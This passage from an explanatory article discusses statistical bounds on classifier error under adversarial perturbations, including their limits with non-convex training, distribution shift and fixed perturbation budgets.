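The theorem extends to other learning methods that minimise a convex cost with penalties for violated constraints. Classification is harder because the theorem also requires that, for any fixed choice of parameters, an example has zero probability of lying exactly on the edge of its constraint. A support vector machine, trained with a target margin of at least 1, can violate this condition. If all its weights are zero and its constant term is 1, every example labelled +1 has a margin of exactly 1. There is already a way to handle this problem when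 there is no attacker. Campi and colleagues expect it to work with an attacker too, but they leave the proof to later work. The method also doesn't yet cover deep networks, whose training problem is not convex.

### One distribution, one budget, one classifier

A held-out bracket applies to the distribution that produced the sample. Campi and colleagues prove an inequality that allows for a limited shift. Suppose new data comes from a distribution within Wasserstein distance $\mu$ of the old one. Turning the old distribution into the new one then requires moving at most a share $\mu/t$ of the examples further than $t$. The clean risk on the new data is therefore at most the old adversarial risk at budget $t$ plus $\mu/t$. If the old adversarial risk at a budget of 0.25 is at most 40% and $\mu$ is 0.01, the new clean risk is at most 44%. This helps only if the designer has a reliable upper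 limit on $\mu$, which the held-out sample cannot provide.

The bracket also applies only to the stated set of alterations. A certificate for small changes to pixel values does not cover a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign, unless those changes fall within the budget. Retraining creates a new classifier, so the tester has to repeat the attack and the verification, preferably on a fresh sample.

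The bracket also doesn't show why the classifier is vulnerable. A network with steep scores and one with small margins can both have an adversarial risk of 64%, and so can the best possible classifier on a distribution with heavily overlapping classes. Smoother scores might help the first network, but the best possible classifier cannot improve unless the budget or the data changes.
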